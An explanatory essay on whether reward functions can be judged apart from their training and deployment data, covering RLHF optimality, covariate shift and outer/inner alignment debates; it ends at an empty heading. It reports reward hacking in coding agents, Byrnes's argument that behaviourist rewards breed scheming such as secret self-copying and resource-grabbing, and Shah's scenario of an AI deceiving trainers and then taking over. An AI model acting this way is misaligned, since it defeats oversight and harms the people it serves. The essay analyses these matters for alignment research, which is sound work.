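# Can a reward function be judged apart from the data it is applied to?

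## What is a reward function, and which data does it meet?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, using numerical scores. The reward function is the rule that assigns a score to an action in a given situation, or to an answer to a given question. Training then adjusts the system so that it gets high scores more often. Engineers have used the method for board games, video games and robots, and it is now a standard stage in building language models such as ChatGPT and Claude.

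A reward function produces scores only when someone applies it to particular cases, and those cases differ from one use to the next. People who build these systems often call a reward function good or bad as if its quality didn't depend on the cases. Whether that judgment can apply to the function alone, or only to the function together with its cases, depends partly on how we define a few terms.

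### States, actions and returns

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains the vocabulary of reinforcement learning with a thermostat that must keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, say 65°F. The action is to switch the heater on or off. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, in general by giving each action a probability. It is the part that training changes. The transition dynamics are the probabilities that an action in one state leads to each possible next state, which here depend on how fast the room warms and cools. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise.

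The general notation is R(s, a, s′), for a state s, an action a and the state s′ that follows. The thermostat's reward depends only on s′. If the designer also charged for fuel, it would depend on a as well. A policy's return is the total reward it collects, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

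Training looks for a policy whose return is high on average over possible runs. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its starting state, each action under the policy, and each next state under the dynamics. R is not a factor in that product. It assigns a number to every triple, including triples that never occur, while the starting states, the policy and the dynamics determine how much each number counts towards the average. If the thermostat is moved to a draughty house with a weak heater, R is still the same function, but on a January night every policy may score zero, which leaves nothing to learn from.

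### Rewards for language models

Nobody can write down a reward function R for "a helpful answer", so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a learned one instead. Engineers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements of its answers and use them to fit a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Finally, the language model answers a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training shifts the language model towards higher-scoring answers.

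Much of the thermostat's machinery falls away here, as Lambert points out. The state is a prompt from a dataset, the action is the whole answer, and the episode ends there. The usual set-up has no transition dynamics, because the answer does not determine the next prompt. (They come back when a language model works through a task in many steps.) Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the quantity that training maximises in a form equivalent to this:

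average over prompts x in S of [ average over answers y from π of r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀) ]

S is the set of training prompts, r the reward model, π the policy and π₀ the reference policy from which training starts. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy, and λ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. The penalty protects abilities that the starting model already has and limits the damage from errors in r. The reward model is only a proxy reward, used in place of the true reward, which would score behaviour as the designers want but which they cannot compute.

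A learned model is one of several sources of reward. The thermostat's reward is programmed, so anyone can read the formula and work out its value for any temperature. Other rewards come from automatic checks, such as whether a sum matches the answer key or a program passes its tests. The rule "all tests pass" is short, but every task has its own tests, so most of the function's content is in the dataset. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) accordingly calls the hidden tests of a coding task its "reward labels".

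In 2018, Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that a system learn what to achieve from a user's feedback, through a reward model, and how to achieve it through reinforcement learning. Alternatively, people can rate the system live, as in COACH, an early algorithm that Lambert describes, where a person's positive and negative feedback tunes the learning directly. COACH has no reward function separate from the person, so there is nothing to rerun on other data. Leike and colleagues thought feedback on every action was impractical in most cases, because a system can need weeks of play to learn a single Atari game.

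### The four distributions

A distribution here means a set of cases and how common each one is. A reward function can be applied to four such distributions.

| Distribution | Contents | Does the reward score it? | Does it change while the policy trains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting data | The examples from which a reward model learned | Yes, while engineers fit the model | Only if they collect new examples and refit |
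| Test set | Examples held back to measure how good the reward is | Yes, for measurement only | No |
| Training distribution | Training prompts or situations, with the policy's own outputs | Yes, and these scores change the policy | Yes, constantly |
| Deployment distribution | What users bring to the finished system, and what it does in response | Usually not | It comes afterwards, and shifts with users and uses |

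InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe ChatGPT followed, shows how much these datasets can differ even within one careful project. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI fitted the reward model to comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts, some from customers and some from hired labellers. It then trained the policy on 31,000 prompts, all from customers. Most of the comparisons were of answers by earlier, supervised models, but during policy training the reward model had to score the current policy's answers. For testing, OpenAI held back prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training set. All the customer prompts came from the Playground, a web page for trying models out, and OpenAI used no data from customers who ran the models in production.

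In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) distinguish the data used to fit a reward function from the data it scores when a policy is trained. The fitting data follow ρ_label(x) · π₀(y | x), where ρ_label is the distribution of prompts chosen for labelling and π₀ is the older policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the answers. The data scored in training follow ρ(x) · π(y | x), where ρ is the distribution of prompts given to the current policy, π. Both the prompts and the answers can differ from those in the fitting data, and the answers keep changing because training changes π.

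The prompts can also change during training. *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (2026) lists what determines the prompts at each step: the training corpus, the curriculum (a rule for which tasks come when, and how often), filters for difficulty and the sampling schedule. None of these appears in the formula for the reward.

In RLHF, the reward model influences the policy only through training prompts and on-policy outputs (those of the current policy). The reward model is usually not used in deployment, but Razin and colleagues note an exception. With best-of-N sampling, the system drafts several answers to a user's prompt and returns the one with the highest score, so the reward model is applied to deployment prompts too.

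Even inside the training distribution, a reward does not always give the policy something to learn from. GRPO, a common training algorithm, compares several attempts at the same task, so a task on which all attempts earn the same reward contributes nothing. In the runs that Zhang and colleagues traced, 2,365 of 3,840 groups of attempts had differences in reward. The set of programs used to check a reward function can also be very small. Although the policy will submit many different programs, collections of coding tasks commonly admit a task after running its tests on just two: the original code, which must fail, and the reference fix, which must pass.

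### Three meanings of "good"

Sometimes "a good reward" means one that gives the better of two answers the higher score. Razin and colleagues define accuracy as the share of output pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the true reward. This share depends on the distribution of pairs, which the definition leaves unspecified. They warn that accuracy on a standard benchmark may mislead if the training prompts or the policy's outputs differ greatly from the benchmark's.

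A stronger claim is that the reward is safe to maximise, meaning that a policy that drives the score very high also does well by the true reward. Writers on "outer alignment" often have something like this in mind, though they dispute the definition. Rare errors that barely lower an accuracy figure matter a great deal here, because optimisation pushes the policy towards answers with inflated scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its main title with Lambert's book, describes the resulting failure, reward hacking, as partly a problem of shifted distributions. A reward function can predict well on the distribution it was fitted to and still predict badly on the one the optimised policy produces. Typical symptoms are repetitive or wordy answers that score well but that people dislike.

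Or the speaker may mean that a particular starting policy, trained with the reward on particular tasks for a particular length of time, will behave well, including on tasks outside the training set. Razin and colleagues prove that even with a reward model that ranks answers perfectly, training can be arbitrarily slow if the model gives nearly equal scores to all the answers that the starting policy is likely to produce.

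Ranking errors do not always do visible harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model twice on the same 250 programming tasks, changing only the tests that decided the reward. One run used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used a separate set of about a hundred per task. Among programs that earned reward from the original tests but failed the larger set, 48% were actually wrong. Yet after 400 training steps, the model trained with the larger set scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on held-out tasks. This was a short run with a small model, so it does not rule out worse effects at scale, but it does show that the first meaning is distinct from the third.

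### An invented example: "the tests pass"

Suppose a company trains a model to write programs, and the reward is 1 if a program passes its task's tests and 0 otherwise. The company and all its numbers are invented. On tasks with sound tests, a rewarded program is right 98% of the time. On tasks with faulty tests, which let most wrong programs through, a rewarded program is right 10% of the time. Assume that the model's programs pass equally often on both kinds of task. If 5% of the tasks have faulty tests, the share of rewarded programs that are right is

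0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.936,

or about 94%. If half the tasks have faulty tests, it is

0.50 × 0.98 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.54.

The function is the same in both cases, so it returns the same number for the same task and program. But an engineer would probably keep it after checking it on the first collection and reject it after checking it on the second.

The two shares also depend on the assumption of equal pass rates. If the model passes faulty tests twice as often as sound ones, the shares fall to about 90% and 39%, with no change in the tasks. So the shares depend on the policy as well, and training can change the policy. Some of that change may be outright cheating. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) treats reward hacking in coding as a special case of the false positive (a wrong solution that passes), where the agent exploits a leak, for example by fetching the known fix from the internet.

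A faulty share of 5% is plausible. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark for evaluating models, and found tests that check too little in 4.1% of tasks by automated review and 9.4% by human review. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of tasks were broken in some way. The closest equivalent for training data is the audit by Zhang and colleagues of SWE-Gym, a collection of real software repairs. They used two AI models as judges and counted a passing repair as wrong only if running a further script exposed the fault. By that rule, 26.1% of 1,854 distinct passing repairs were wrong. The wrong repairs were spread over more than half of the tasks that had any passing repair, so real tasks do not divide neatly into sound and faulty as the invented ones do.

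SWE-Gym's tests also err in the other direction, by rejecting correct repairs. The audit found such a test in 55% of the tasks that the judges assessed. A test might, for example, call a private method that the task description never mentions. Where they could, Zhang and colleagues left the tests alone and added the missing requirement to the description. On one task, adding a single sentence raised the untrained model's passes from zero to seven in eight attempts. The check that produced the reward stayed the same, but it became fair because the prompt changed.

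The 94% and 54% figures do not predict what a policy learns from such errors. When Zhang and colleagues trained on 512 audited tasks instead of 512 original ones of similar difficulty, scores on two held-out benchmarks rose by 2.4 and 2.7 points. Adding tests that caught a quarter of the previously passing wrong repairs made no detectable difference.

### The question

The invented reward gives 1 to wrong programs on certain tasks, and it makes those errors whatever data it is applied to. Someone could argue that it was therefore bad all along, and that the mix of tasks only affects how soon anybody notices. But a reward for open-ended work will nearly always have errors somewhere, so an engineer can't decide whether to use it from a list of errors alone. The engineer also needs to weight the errors, and in this example the weights come from the tasks and the policy.

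It would be useful to judge a reward function without having to weight the data it is applied to. Leike and colleagues wrote that one advantage of a separate reward model is that, once people understand the reward function, "we know what the agent is optimizing for". On that view, a team could inspect a reward function once, approve it and reuse it elsewhere.

For any one of the three meanings of "good", people can judge a fixed reward function alone if the verdict stays the same across all the task collections, environments and starting policies with which somebody might plausibly use it. Otherwise, "good" describes the function and its data together, and anyone who approves a reward has to name the data as well.

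## When would the objective alone settle what a system learns?

Under certain ideal conditions, the mix of training prompts does not affect the best policy that training can reach, so people can judge the objective without knowing the mix. The intuition behind this result is older than language models. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied how to infer the reward function a system is optimising from its behaviour. They called the reward function, rather than the policy, the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

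The thermostat's reward, for instance, carries over to another house unchanged, while its policy may need relearning to suit the new heater and insulation. In The Gradient's example of a self-driving car, engineers estimate from human driving how much different features of a drive matter, then use standard reinforcement learning to find the policy. They don't need a detailed account of how the human drivers chose their actions.

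However, the claim is plausible only for the right reward function, and behaviour alone does not identify that function. Ng and Russell characterised the set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always belongs to this set because it makes every policy equally good. Two reward functions that explain the same behaviour in one house may make different behaviour optimal in another.

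Leike and colleagues, who separated learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it, gave a short proof that a right reward function exists. Let H be the set of histories (records of what the system observed and did) in which the system behaves as its user wants. Suppose a reward function gives a reward every few steps if and only if the history so far is in H. If some policy can stay inside H with certainty, then any policy that maximises this reward will stay inside H. The proof doesn't help anyone find the function, because writing down H requires already knowing which of all possible histories the user would accept. Leike and colleagues offered it only to justify the hope that a reward function could, in principle, capture everything the user wants.

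### The best policy for each prompt

A more informative result concerns RLHF. The derivation below follows Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, who write β for the strength of the KL penalty, the λ of the earlier formula. Let w(x) be the share of prompt x in the training distribution. Training tries to maximise

sum over x of w(x) · J(x),

where J(x) = sum over y of π(y | x) · [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ].

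J(x) is the average reward at prompt x minus the penalty there.

1. Suppose the policy can set its probabilities at each prompt separately. J(x) then depends only on the settings at x, and the best policy overall is the one that makes every J(x) as large as possible. Multiplying J(x) by a positive number w(x) does not move its maximum, so w(x) drops out.

2. Since r equals β log exp(r/β), both terms fit inside one logarithm:

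J(x) = −β · sum over y of π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / [ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ] ).

3. The quantities π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) do not generally add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, Z(x), gives a proper set of probabilities:

   π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

   In terms of π*, the formula becomes J(x) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

4. Z(x) does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. J(x) is therefore largest when π equals π*, and nowhere else.

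For every prompt with a positive share of the training data, then, the best policy is proportional to the reference policy times exp(r(x, y)/β). A training set of 90% poem prompts and 10% tax questions has the same optimum for every prompt as one with the shares reversed. This holds for any reward function, so an engineer could work out what the optimal policy does with a prompt without knowing how common the prompt is.

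The optimal policy still depends on the reference policy π₀. Suppose a prompt has a good answer worth 1 and a poor one worth 0, with β at 0.5. If the reference policy gives the good answer 10% of the time, the optimal policy gives it 45% of the time. If the reference policy gives it 0.1% of the time, the optimal policy gives it only 0.7% of the time. With rewards between 0 and 1, no answer can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely as before, which is about 7.4 times here. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves more generally that an optimal policy can give exactly the answers that the reference policy can give, and that the ratio between the two policies' probabilities for each answer is bounded. An answer that the reference policy never gives stays at zero probability however high its reward, because any positive probability would make the penalty infinite, as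 *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out.

The exponential also magnifies mistakes in the reward. Suppose β is 0.1, all answers to a prompt deserve the same score, and the reward model overrates one of them by 0.5. If the reference policy gives that answer once in a thousand times, the average error on its outputs is only 0.0005, but the optimal policy gives the answer 13% of the time. For this reason, *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) judges a learned reward by the true reward that its optimal policy earns. The paper notes that small prediction error under the reference policy does not by itself control that quantity. So even with the prompt weights gone, an engineer needs to know the reference policy and the penalty strength to tell whether a flaw in r matters.

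### The best policy from every state

A similar result holds for tasks with many steps. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) cites a 1959 theorem by Bellman and Dreyfus, which states that one policy achieves the highest possible expected return from every starting state. The theorem applies to tabular policies, which have a separate entry for each state.

The best action depends on the system's current state, not on how it got there. In state s, it is the action a with the highest average of R(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′) over the possible next states s′, where V*(s′) is the best expected return from s′. A table can record that action for s without changing the entry for any other state, so improving the return from one starting state never requires lowering the return from another. The thermostat's best policy is therefore the same whether most mornings begin at 50°F or at 65°F.

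The transition dynamics stay in the calculation because they determine how likely each next state s′ is. A reward function and a discount factor are therefore not enough to determine the best policy in a multi-step task, and the environment's dynamics must also be specified.

### What the result needs

The RLHF derivation rests on four conditions, and the theorem for decision processes needs close equivalents.

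- Every prompt that matters appears in training. If w(x) is zero, J(x) has no effect on the total and any behaviour at x is equally optimal. Rafailov and colleagues accordingly state their solution for the prompts in the dataset.
- The policy has unlimited capacity, so that it can change its answers to one prompt without changing its answers to any other.
- Optimisation is perfect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the theorem as an "idealized finite-action calculation", and the training algorithms that engineers use, such as PPO, only approximate the optimum. In multi-step tasks the objective need not be concave even for a tabular policy, as *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* shows, so step-by-step improvement lacks the usual guarantee of reaching the top. Leike and colleagues add that a system may explore too little to find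 the best policy, even when its reward is correct.
- The reward function gives a number for every possible answer to those prompts, including answers that nobody has written yet. A reward model does return a number for any text. To conclude that the optimal policy is good, and not merely that it is optimal, people also need those numbers to be right.

In practice, the first two conditions are hard to satisfy together. Most of what users type is new, so developers rely on training on some prompts to improve behaviour on others. If a policy had unlimited capacity and separate settings for each prompt, training would not improve its answers to new prompts, because the objective would not favour any answer to a prompt outside the training set. Neural networks generalise because the same parameters determine their answers to many prompts. But this also means that a change that improves the answer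 to one prompt can worsen the answer to another, so the first step of the derivation fails.

### One answer for two kinds of prompt

Suppose that users ask a system how many millilitres there are in a pint. The right answer for British users is 568 (answer A) and for American users 473 (answer B). Each prompt names the user's country. The reward function takes the country into account and pays 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. The policy is too limited to use the country, so it gives answer A with the same probability q to everybody. If a share w of the prompts is British, the expected reward is

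wq + (1 − w)(1 − q) = (1 − w) + (2w − 1)q.

This is largest at q = 1 when w is above one half, and at q = 0 when w is below one half. With 51% British prompts, the optimal policy gives every American the British figure, and with 49%, it gives every Briton the American one. The reward function is the same in both cases, and it scores every answer correctly.

With a KL penalty, the optimal q still depends on w but changes gradually instead of jumping. If the reference policy gives the two answers equally often and β is 0.1, the optimal q is 88% when British prompts make up 60% of the total and 12% when they make up 40%. A policy that could base its answer on the country would be right more than 99.99% of the time for both groups, at either share.

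A designer might try to settle this within the reward function by giving larger rewards for the answers that matter most. Suppose a correct British answer receives reward *a* and a correct American one receives reward *b*. Without the penalty, the optimal policy now gives answer A whenever *wa* is greater than (1 − *w*)*b*. Tripling *a* has the same effect as tripling the number of British prompts. So the designer can favour the British, but has to know the mix of prompts to choose the right reward. If the British write only a tenth of the prompts, for example, *a* has to be more than nine times *b*.

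Defenders of the reward function can fairly reply that the fault lies with the policy. This reward is perfect in the first sense of "good", because it ranks answers correctly. In the third sense, which concerns what a particular policy will learn, it is good for one group of users and useless for the other, and w determines which group benefits. Today's language models can read the name of a country, so they would avoid this conflict. The example proves only that such conflicts can occur even when the reward is flawless. Experiments are needed to find out how often they occur in large models.

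Multi-step tasks have the same difficulty. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) starts from the usual definition of an optimal policy, one that does at least as well as every other policy from every state. When policies don't have a separate entry for each state, there may be no such policy, because one may be better from state s and another from state t. The definition doesn't rank these two policies, so someone has to decide how much each state counts. For tasks that never end, the paper recommends maximising average reward per step instead. This ranks all policies, but it does so by weighting states according to how often each policy visits them.

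### The same dividing line in statistics

Statisticians reached a similar conclusion about fitting models to data. In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, Shimodaira (2000) considered cases where the inputs used for fitting are distributed differently from those in the population of interest, but the relation between input and output is the same. If the class of models contains the true relation, unweighted fitting is optimal in the limit of large samples. If it doesn't, the best approach in that limit is to weight each example by how common its input is in the population relative to the fitting data, so that an example whose input is three times as common in the population counts three times as much.

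If the true relation between two quantities is a straight line, fitting a line to enough data from any stretch of it will recover that line. If the true relation is the curve y = x², the best-fitting line has a slope of 1 when the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a slope of 3 when they are spread evenly between 1 and 2. No straight line matches the curve, so the choice of line depends on where the predictions need to be good.

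*Lecture 3* (Feng and Tian, 2024), a set of slides on covariate shift, shows that at each input the true model's expected score is at least as high as any other model's, and that the gap is a KL divergence. Since these gaps are never negative, the true model's average score is also at least as high as any other model's, however the inputs are weighted. This proof has the same structure as the RLHF derivation. The weights matter when no available model is best at every input.

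Even when the truth is in the class, the data affect how quickly the fit improves. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove that the excess error on the target inputs shrinks roughly in proportion to

Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹) / n.

Here n is the number of examples, and I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of the fitting data and the target data, which measure how sensitive each kind of data is to the model's parameters. Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. If a parameter matters a lot in the target data but hardly affects the fitting data, the expression is large and learning is slow. Ge and colleagues also prove that no other method can do better by more than a constant factor. By analogy, a training mix with very few tax questions might have the same ideal optimum as a balanced mix,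 but a model trained on it might still be far from that optimum when the training budget runs out.

### Rewards condemned on any data

It may be easier to show that a reward function is bad whatever the data than to show what it leads to, because if it ignores something important, no choice of prompts can change that. For example, the formula for π* implies that if an honest answer and an undetectable lie always receive the same reward, the optimal policy keeps them in the same ratio as the reference policy. Training on more prompts, or on a different mix, does not make the lie less likely relative to the honest answer.

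Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a much broader argument of this kind in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025). He calls a reward function behaviourist if it depends only on the system's externally visible actions and the state of the world. Game scores and RLHF reward models are both behaviourist. A curiosity reward is not, because it depends on something internal, namely whether what the system encounters is new to it. Byrnes thinks human social and moral drives are also not behaviourist, because they respond to a person's thoughts as well as to behaviour.

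Byrnes argues that a penalty for stealing is in practice a penalty for getting caught stealing, because overseers cannot catch every violation. Training will therefore reward "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" more consistently than "follow the rules", and over time the system will acquire the former motive. Byrnes expects a sufficiently capable system to generalise from there to scheming. It will seem cooperative, but would secretly copy itself onto the internet and amass resources if it were sure of success, because money, computers and helpers outside the laboratory would raise almost any score. He concedes that this argument is "not airtight", because reinforcement learning does not generally find the highest-scoring policy.

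Two of the objections Byrnes discusses would keep the reward and change the data. In the first, developers add honeypots, which are staged chances to misbehave where overseers are certain to catch the system. Byrnes replies that the system would learn which chances are traps, much as a prisoner punished for failed escapes still wants to leave when the guards are gone. In the second, developers train the reward model on many more labelled examples. He replies that a system able to fool a human observer can also fool a classifier trained on human labels, probably more easily, since classifiers behave strangely on unfamiliar inputs.

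In the comments on Byrnes's post, Rohin objects that rewards depend on what a system did over some bounded period, so secret power-seeking should appeal to the system only if it increases reward within that period, which is currently short. This is an objection about data, because the period depends largely on the length of the training tasks. Byrnes answers that a learner with real foresight need not be limited by the length of its training episodes, and gives the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a thirty-year career plan. Rohin also argues that overseers do not have to be perfect, only good enough that the system cannot systematically exploit them. Byrnes grants that AI assistants might stop a system from drifting far towards scheming, but says his claim is about what the system would want, whether or not it ever gets the chance to act on it.

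Another commenter asks whether the argument applies equally to any imperfect reward that depends on the system's internal state, since a system could learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity. Byrnes partly agrees, saying it applies to some such rewards, including curiosity. This weakens the case that dependence on behaviour is the decisive flaw. The problem may instead be that the reward is imperfect and the learner is good at finding imperfections.

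Data may also influence whether the bad motive develops at all. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study when training selects for reasoning about the reward itself rather than behaviour that happens to score well. In the model, more diverse training tasks make such reward-seeking more likely to become dominant. The rarer reward-seeking is in the starting policy, the more diversity this takes. Reward-seeking is not the same as scheming, and a toy model is weak evidence about real systems. Still, if the pattern holds, the same behaviourist reward could be fairly safe on a narrow set of tasks and dangerous on a broad one.

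Byrnes could accept this and keep most of his argument. He agrees that a system could in principle be kept too ignorant to devise such schemes, and a program trained only on Go positions has little chance to learn about laboratories and overseers. But he doubts that a system so limited could do the work people want from advanced AI. He also restricts his argument to systems that get most of their competence from reinforcement learning, which in his view was not true of language models in 2025. His verdict is therefore about behaviourist rewards combined with a powerful learner and tasks broad enough to make that learner generally capable.

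## Can a reward function be called aligned without naming the training data?

AI safety researchers call an objective "outer aligned" if doing well by it means doing what people wanted. The term seems to apply to a reward function alone, whatever the learner or its tasks. Inner alignment is the separate matter of whether the trained system actually pursues that objective. In 2020 several researchers tried to define outer alignment, and they disagreed about whether the definition should include the training data.

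### The objective at its optimum

Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce both terms, admitted that judging an objective in isolation is odd, since the safety of the finished model also depends on the network's design and the learning algorithm. He did it anyway because objectives tend to outlast methods. For example, "train an image classifier" remained a usable objective while engineers replaced one network design after another.

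*Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) defines an objective as outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it, "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data", are trying to do what people want. Because this must hold for all optimal models, a reward of zero everywhere fails, since harmful policies are optimal under it too. Assuming perfect training excludes failures of the algorithm, and assuming infinite data excludes failures to generalise to new cases, which leaves only the objective to assess.

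John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, asked where the infinite data come from. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected reward, and an expectation needs a distribution, which he took to be the training distribution. If a trained system then behaves badly in use, either the algorithm failed to find a policy that would have scored higher in training, or the bad system was optimal for that objective in that training environment. Wentworth counts the second case as an outer alignment failure. He compares it to birth control. Wanting contraceptive pills didn't reduce how many offspring our ancestors had, because there were no pills, so evolution didn't select against it. Reproductive success in the old environment was a different objective from reproductive success in the modern one.

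More data from the old environment would not have helped. If the data come from both environments, somebody has to choose the proportions, and Wentworth argued that different proportions give different optimal policies. Hubinger replied that this doesn't apply to supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, because a perfect score there requires the right answer on every example, however rare. Wentworth answered with medical scans, which don't contain enough information to settle a diagnosis. With unlimited data, identical scans would turn up from patients with and without cancer. Suppose that 20% of patients with a certain scan have cancer in a screening programme, and 60% in a specialist clinic. A system that must answer yes or no will be right more often if it answers "no" in the screening programme and "yes" in the clinic.

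The RLHF derivation supports Hubinger's view when the derivation's conditions hold. But Wentworth's scans are a harder case than the British and American pints, because the input lacks the information needed to determine the right answer, so even a policy with unlimited capacity has to guess from probabilities.

For reinforcement learning, Hubinger made the definition more specific by requiring the model to follow the optimal policy for "the actual MDP that it experiences". An MDP, or Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, transition dynamics and rewards. When a commenter asked whether this meant training or deployment, he said deployment. That answers the question about proportions, because each case now counts as often as the model will meet it. The definition then no longer depends on the training data, but it does depend on the deployment distribution, which people usually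 know less about.

Richard Ngo further objected that any model receives only finitely many inputs, so one that had merely memorised the right answers to them would count as optimal. Another commenter added that if memorisers aren't trying to do what people want, no objective can pass the test. Hubinger also conceded that the original reward function may not be well defined over the whole world, and that in such cases "outer alignment starts breaking down as a concept".

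### Aligned on the training distribution

Ngo objected to Wentworth's version as well. He argued that no training environment matches the world exactly or contains every danger in it, so if outer alignment includes the environment, practically every failure in deployment counts as an outer alignment failure. Wentworth replied that the environments don't have to match, but training has to produce systems that withstand the distribution shifts people care about, which is the aim of research on learning causal structure. He did accept that his notion could be split into two conditions: the reward would give good policies high scores on the deployment distribution, and policies that do well in training also do well in deployment.

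Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, liked that split but preferred a narrower first half. In his version, a reward function is outer aligned if it incentivises good behaviour on the training distribution, and how the learned policy behaves in deployment is a matter of robustness, or inner alignment. People can check the first condition by looking at behaviour in training, without making claims about every possible situation. The drawback is that outer alignment becomes only a means to an end. A reward function that gives 100 points for walking into lava would pass if the training maps had no lava, so the robustness condition has to rule out a policy that walks into lava in deployment.

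Jacob Hilton's *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?* (2022) treats outer alignment as a problem of data quality. For reinforcement learning, Hilton defines outer alignment as the condition that some aligned policy gets a higher average reward on the training distribution than any unaligned policy. He worried that people might design an excellent way of supervising AI but carry it out carelessly, so that ordinary errors in the data favour an unaligned policy.

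One critic replied that outer alignment is no more a data-quality problem than a cosmic-ray problem, since the right cosmic rays striking a processor would also produce an aligned system. The critic's point was that a perfect dataset is no use to anyone who can't obtain it. Hilton pointed out that several serious proposals for supervising advanced AI, including debate between AI systems, rely on generic objectives such as reinforcement learning and would fail without good enough data.

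Taken literally, Hilton's condition is almost impossible to meet, because for any aligned policy there is another that acts identically on every training prompt, does harm elsewhere, and earns the same average reward. The definition works better if "aligned" refers to behaviour on the training distribution, which makes it nearly the same as Shah's. Another participant in the 2020 discussion avoided this problem by requiring only that at least one optimal policy be aligned. If an objective meets that condition and training still arrives at a bad optimum, people should change the data rather than the objective.

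### The pull-request scenarios

In 2023 Shah described a quiz he had given to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. In the first scenario, an AI system writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Human programmers check each one, merge it if it is useful, and reward the AI when they merge. During training they always judge correctly. Once deployed, the AI builds "human farms", where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that add useless print statements. The second scenario is the same but adds that the AI had noticed it was in training, and had written useful pull requests to win the humans' trust while already planning to take over.

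Most of the researchers classed the first scenario as outer misalignment, and almost all classed the second as inner misalignment. These classifications can't both be right, because the second scenario is the first with more information. Shah discussed three ways to classify such failures.

People compare the ideal objective the designers had in mind, the design objective they actually built, and the revealed objective that best describes the system's behaviour. A gap between the ideal and design objectives is an outer failure, and a gap between the design and revealed objectives is an inner one. But the design objective here could have been either "a programmer judges that this implements the feature well" or "a programmer would choose to merge this". Both gave the same rewards throughout training and differ only on the human farms. To say which one was the design objective, someone has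 to decide what reward people would have given in a situation that never arose.

The first framing in Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) has the same difficulty. Under this framing, when a system misbehaves competently in a new environment, the failure is outer if the original reward function scores the misbehaviour highly and inner if it doesn't. This works for a small change, such as from playing Go against an AI to playing Go against a person. After a large change, there may be many reasonable ways to extend the original reward function, and whether the failure counts as outer or inner depends on which one people pick.

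When failures are sorted by generalisation, a failure is outer if the feedback on the actual training data was bad, and inner if the feedback was good but the system still went wrong in new situations. This no longer requires anyone to imagine rewards for unseen situations, only for actions the system didn't take in the situations it did see. It also suggests fixing outer failures with better feedback and inner failures with more varied training data. But "good feedback" is still undefined. If it means rewarding good outputs, both scenarios are inner failures. If it means rewarding good outputs produced for good reasons, the second scenario is an outer failure, because the programmers rewarded deception, and the first is ambiguous.

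Ngo's framing 1.5 classifies failures by root cause. A failure is outer if the main cause was incorrect training rewards, and inner if it was the learner's inductive biases, meaning its tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others. He suggests estimating how much the training rewards would have to change to prevent the misbehaviour. If correcting a few data points would prevent it, the failure is clearly outer. His second framing applies the same test to the goals a system has learned instead of its behaviour. His third covers systems that keep learning after deployment, where a failure is outer if better feedback could have changed the system's goals in time to prevent a catastrophe. Shah thought that looking for causes was an improvement but hard to make precise, since failures often have no single root cause.

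*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* attributes the confusion to people not stating whether the objective or the training process is responsible for preventing a given failure. If a narrow question-answering system kidnapped people to get better at its task, we would blame the training process, because we would feel the system should have learned not to do that by itself. If a general AI did the same, we would blame the objective for leaving kidnapping out. The paper proposes deciding these responsibilities beforehand. Shah advised against classifying failures as inner or outer except in a few clear cases, and suggested discussing feedback quality and the data distribution directly.

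### One bug, several verdicts

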